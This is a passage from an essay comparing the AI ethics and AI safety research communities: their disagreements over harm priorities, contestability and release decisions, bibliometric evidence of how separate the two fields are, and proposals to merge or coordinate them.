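The most heated disagreement is over which harms to prioritize. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" against AI safety, which holds that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming, many of them from marginalized groups. On this view, justice for those people has to wait until the speculative risks are dealt with. They also describe a "scoping argument" against AI ethics, which holds that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The distraction argument is partly factual because it assumes that one kind of work takes resources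 from the other, an assumption Roytburg and Miller do not test.

The rest of the disagreement is about priorities. Suppose a government can pay for one of two programs. The first would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths. The second would certainly save 800 people whom faulty medical software is now putting in danger. Even if they agree on all these numbers, someone who adds up expected deaths will choose the first program, while someone who thinks people already in danger have a stronger claim will choose the second.

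The last question is who may decide that a system is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from compromise on this question. Limiting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which worsens the risks they care about most. Making models widely available would spread power but could release a system nobody can control. Much of this dispute is about facts, because a person who became convinced that superintelligence was two years away might accept much more central control.

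Some of the disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. Two people can agree that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and that its benefits are enormous. A more accurate system card would not change either person's mind about whether the developer may accept that risk. One thinks it may if it publishes its reasoning, while the other thinks a company has no right to accept the risk for everyone else and wants a legislature to decide.

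### Granting each tradition what it wants

If the evaluator could perfectly predict error rates but not individual errors, she would know that the benefit software will wrongly flag exactly 300 of 10,000 honest claims, but not which ones. All 300 people would still need a way to clear themselves.

Even if she had a stronger kind of foresight and knew about each wrong flag in advance, a right to contest would still matter, mainly against officials who ignore what they know and against unfair rules. The agency could correct every wrong flag before the letter went out, leaving very few factual errors to contest, but only if it acted on what it knew. Idaho officials accepted that their budget tool gave some participants too little, and it still took a lawsuit to get the tool struck down. The claimant might also object to the rule itself, for example if the agency treats a late form as fraud,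 and knowing exactly how that rule will apply does not justify it.

If the accountability tradition got everything it asks for, everyone affected by an AI system would be told about it, see the records, have a lawyer, and get a hearing within a week before someone who could reverse the decision and award compensation. This would serve the benefit claimant well, but not Adam Raine's parents, because no court can reverse a death. A hearing within a week would also be far too slow for an attack in which models carry out thousands of actions automatically, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to hold the hearing.

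A defender of contestability can reasonably answer that people should be able to object before a model's release, as residents can object to a building before construction starts. But to contest irreversible harm in time, the objectors would need an evidence-based forecast of what the model will do.

The lawyer and the evaluator would therefore keep different priorities even if they agreed on every fact. The lawyer would still want her client's file and a route of appeal, and the evaluator would still want protection against harm that no appeal can undo. One developer can provide both, so by Stevenson's definition the two disagree only when a choice has to be made, for example when the developer has staff for only one of the jobs or a legislature has time to pass only one law.

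### How separate the two communities are

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,555 papers, half from each field, by how much they discussed the other field and combined the two sets of concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Another 72 papers mentioned both sets of concerns without addressing the tensions between them, 59 addressed the tensions and tried to connect the fields, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Rejection was over four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%), and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the "extremely premature" passage as an example.

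The 95.4% figure probably overstates how hostile the relationship is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they measured only a lack of discussion. A researcher who writes about noisy training data may have no reason to mention benefit appeals. The scores also came from a language model, whose initial agreement with the human checkers was modest, at 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the checkers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not independent confirmation.

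Papers that engaged with the other field seldom denied that a risk was serious or that a remedy would work. Of 1,254 coded positions, 71% endorsed a risk or a remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions, and 1.4% contested it. If the traditions mainly disagreed about facts, one might expect more papers to argue that the other side's risks are overstated. But the scarcity of such papers is only weak evidence that the disagreement lies elsewhere, since researchers largely choose to write about risks they believe in.

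Co-authorship shows a similar pattern. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. They would expect 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, so the two groups are moderately separated.

They also call the links between the fields extremely fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between them. The figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from a few people writing a great many papers.

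### Whether to merge their aims

Roytburg and Miller want the fields to merge. They argue that a safe system must be just, and that a just system must be robust and controllable. Their proposals include shared benchmarks, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly. Such a benchmark would be useful to an evaluator, but it would combine the fields' measurements more than their aims, because a claimant wrongly refused by a model that passed could still have nobody to appeal to.

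*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) instead proposes a broader definition of safety. It argues that treating AI safety as the prevention of human extinction may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field's work, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. They conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer.

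Their search terms partly produced this result, because including "robust" alongside "safe" and "align" was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums and most of the preprints where people discuss advanced AI. They acknowledge the cutoff date and the missing sources, and say that extinction risk still deserves attention.

A broader definition of safety would not necessarily include the claimant either. In their 2026 study, the same two researchers found almost no work with affected people or on institutional transparency in the safety literature. An engineer who makes the fraud model less sensitive to typing errors is doing practical safety work that may spare the claimant an appeal, but this work doesn't give her a way to appeal if she still needs one.

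The 2026 study also lists reasons to keep the fields apart. Separate communities can pursue independent lines of research, and forcing them together may weaken both. Researchers who share a conference can look united without resolving their disagreements, and an organization can cite the other side's concerns to deflect criticism while changing nothing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer joint work on particular problems, such as what evaluations can establish. They also want researchers to say whether a dispute is about evidence or values, a distinction close to Stevenson's.

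Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic and expect the differences in worldview to persist, because they think evidence is unlikely to resolve them. This seems to conflict with their comparison to the asteroid, where a few more measurements ended the argument. The two claims are compatible only if people interpret the same evidence about AI differently, as Field's correlations suggest they might.

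Replies to their essay often concern which question matters. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the blogger oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but thinks the important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. The blogger also attributes their essay's popularity mainly to the fact that "people would like it to be true, myself included". Stevenson would have recognized this as an attitude shaping a belief, although it is no evidence that the belief is false.

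Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements and early collection of evidence. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, therefore goes a little too far when it takes them to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature because the laws would have the wrong targets. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that they chose "normal" to offer an alternative to treating AI as an exception to everything known about technology, not to suggest that adapting to AI would be trivial.

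They count transparency among the few measures that help whichever worldview is right, so documentation should be one of the easier things for the two traditions to agree on. But both could agree that developers should publish more and still disagree about what developers should measure first. A team with one month before a release could spend it testing how often the model misleads people who write in Somali, or simulating rare failures in long hacking tasks. If it can't do both, the lawyer and the evaluator have reason to disagree about which it should choose.
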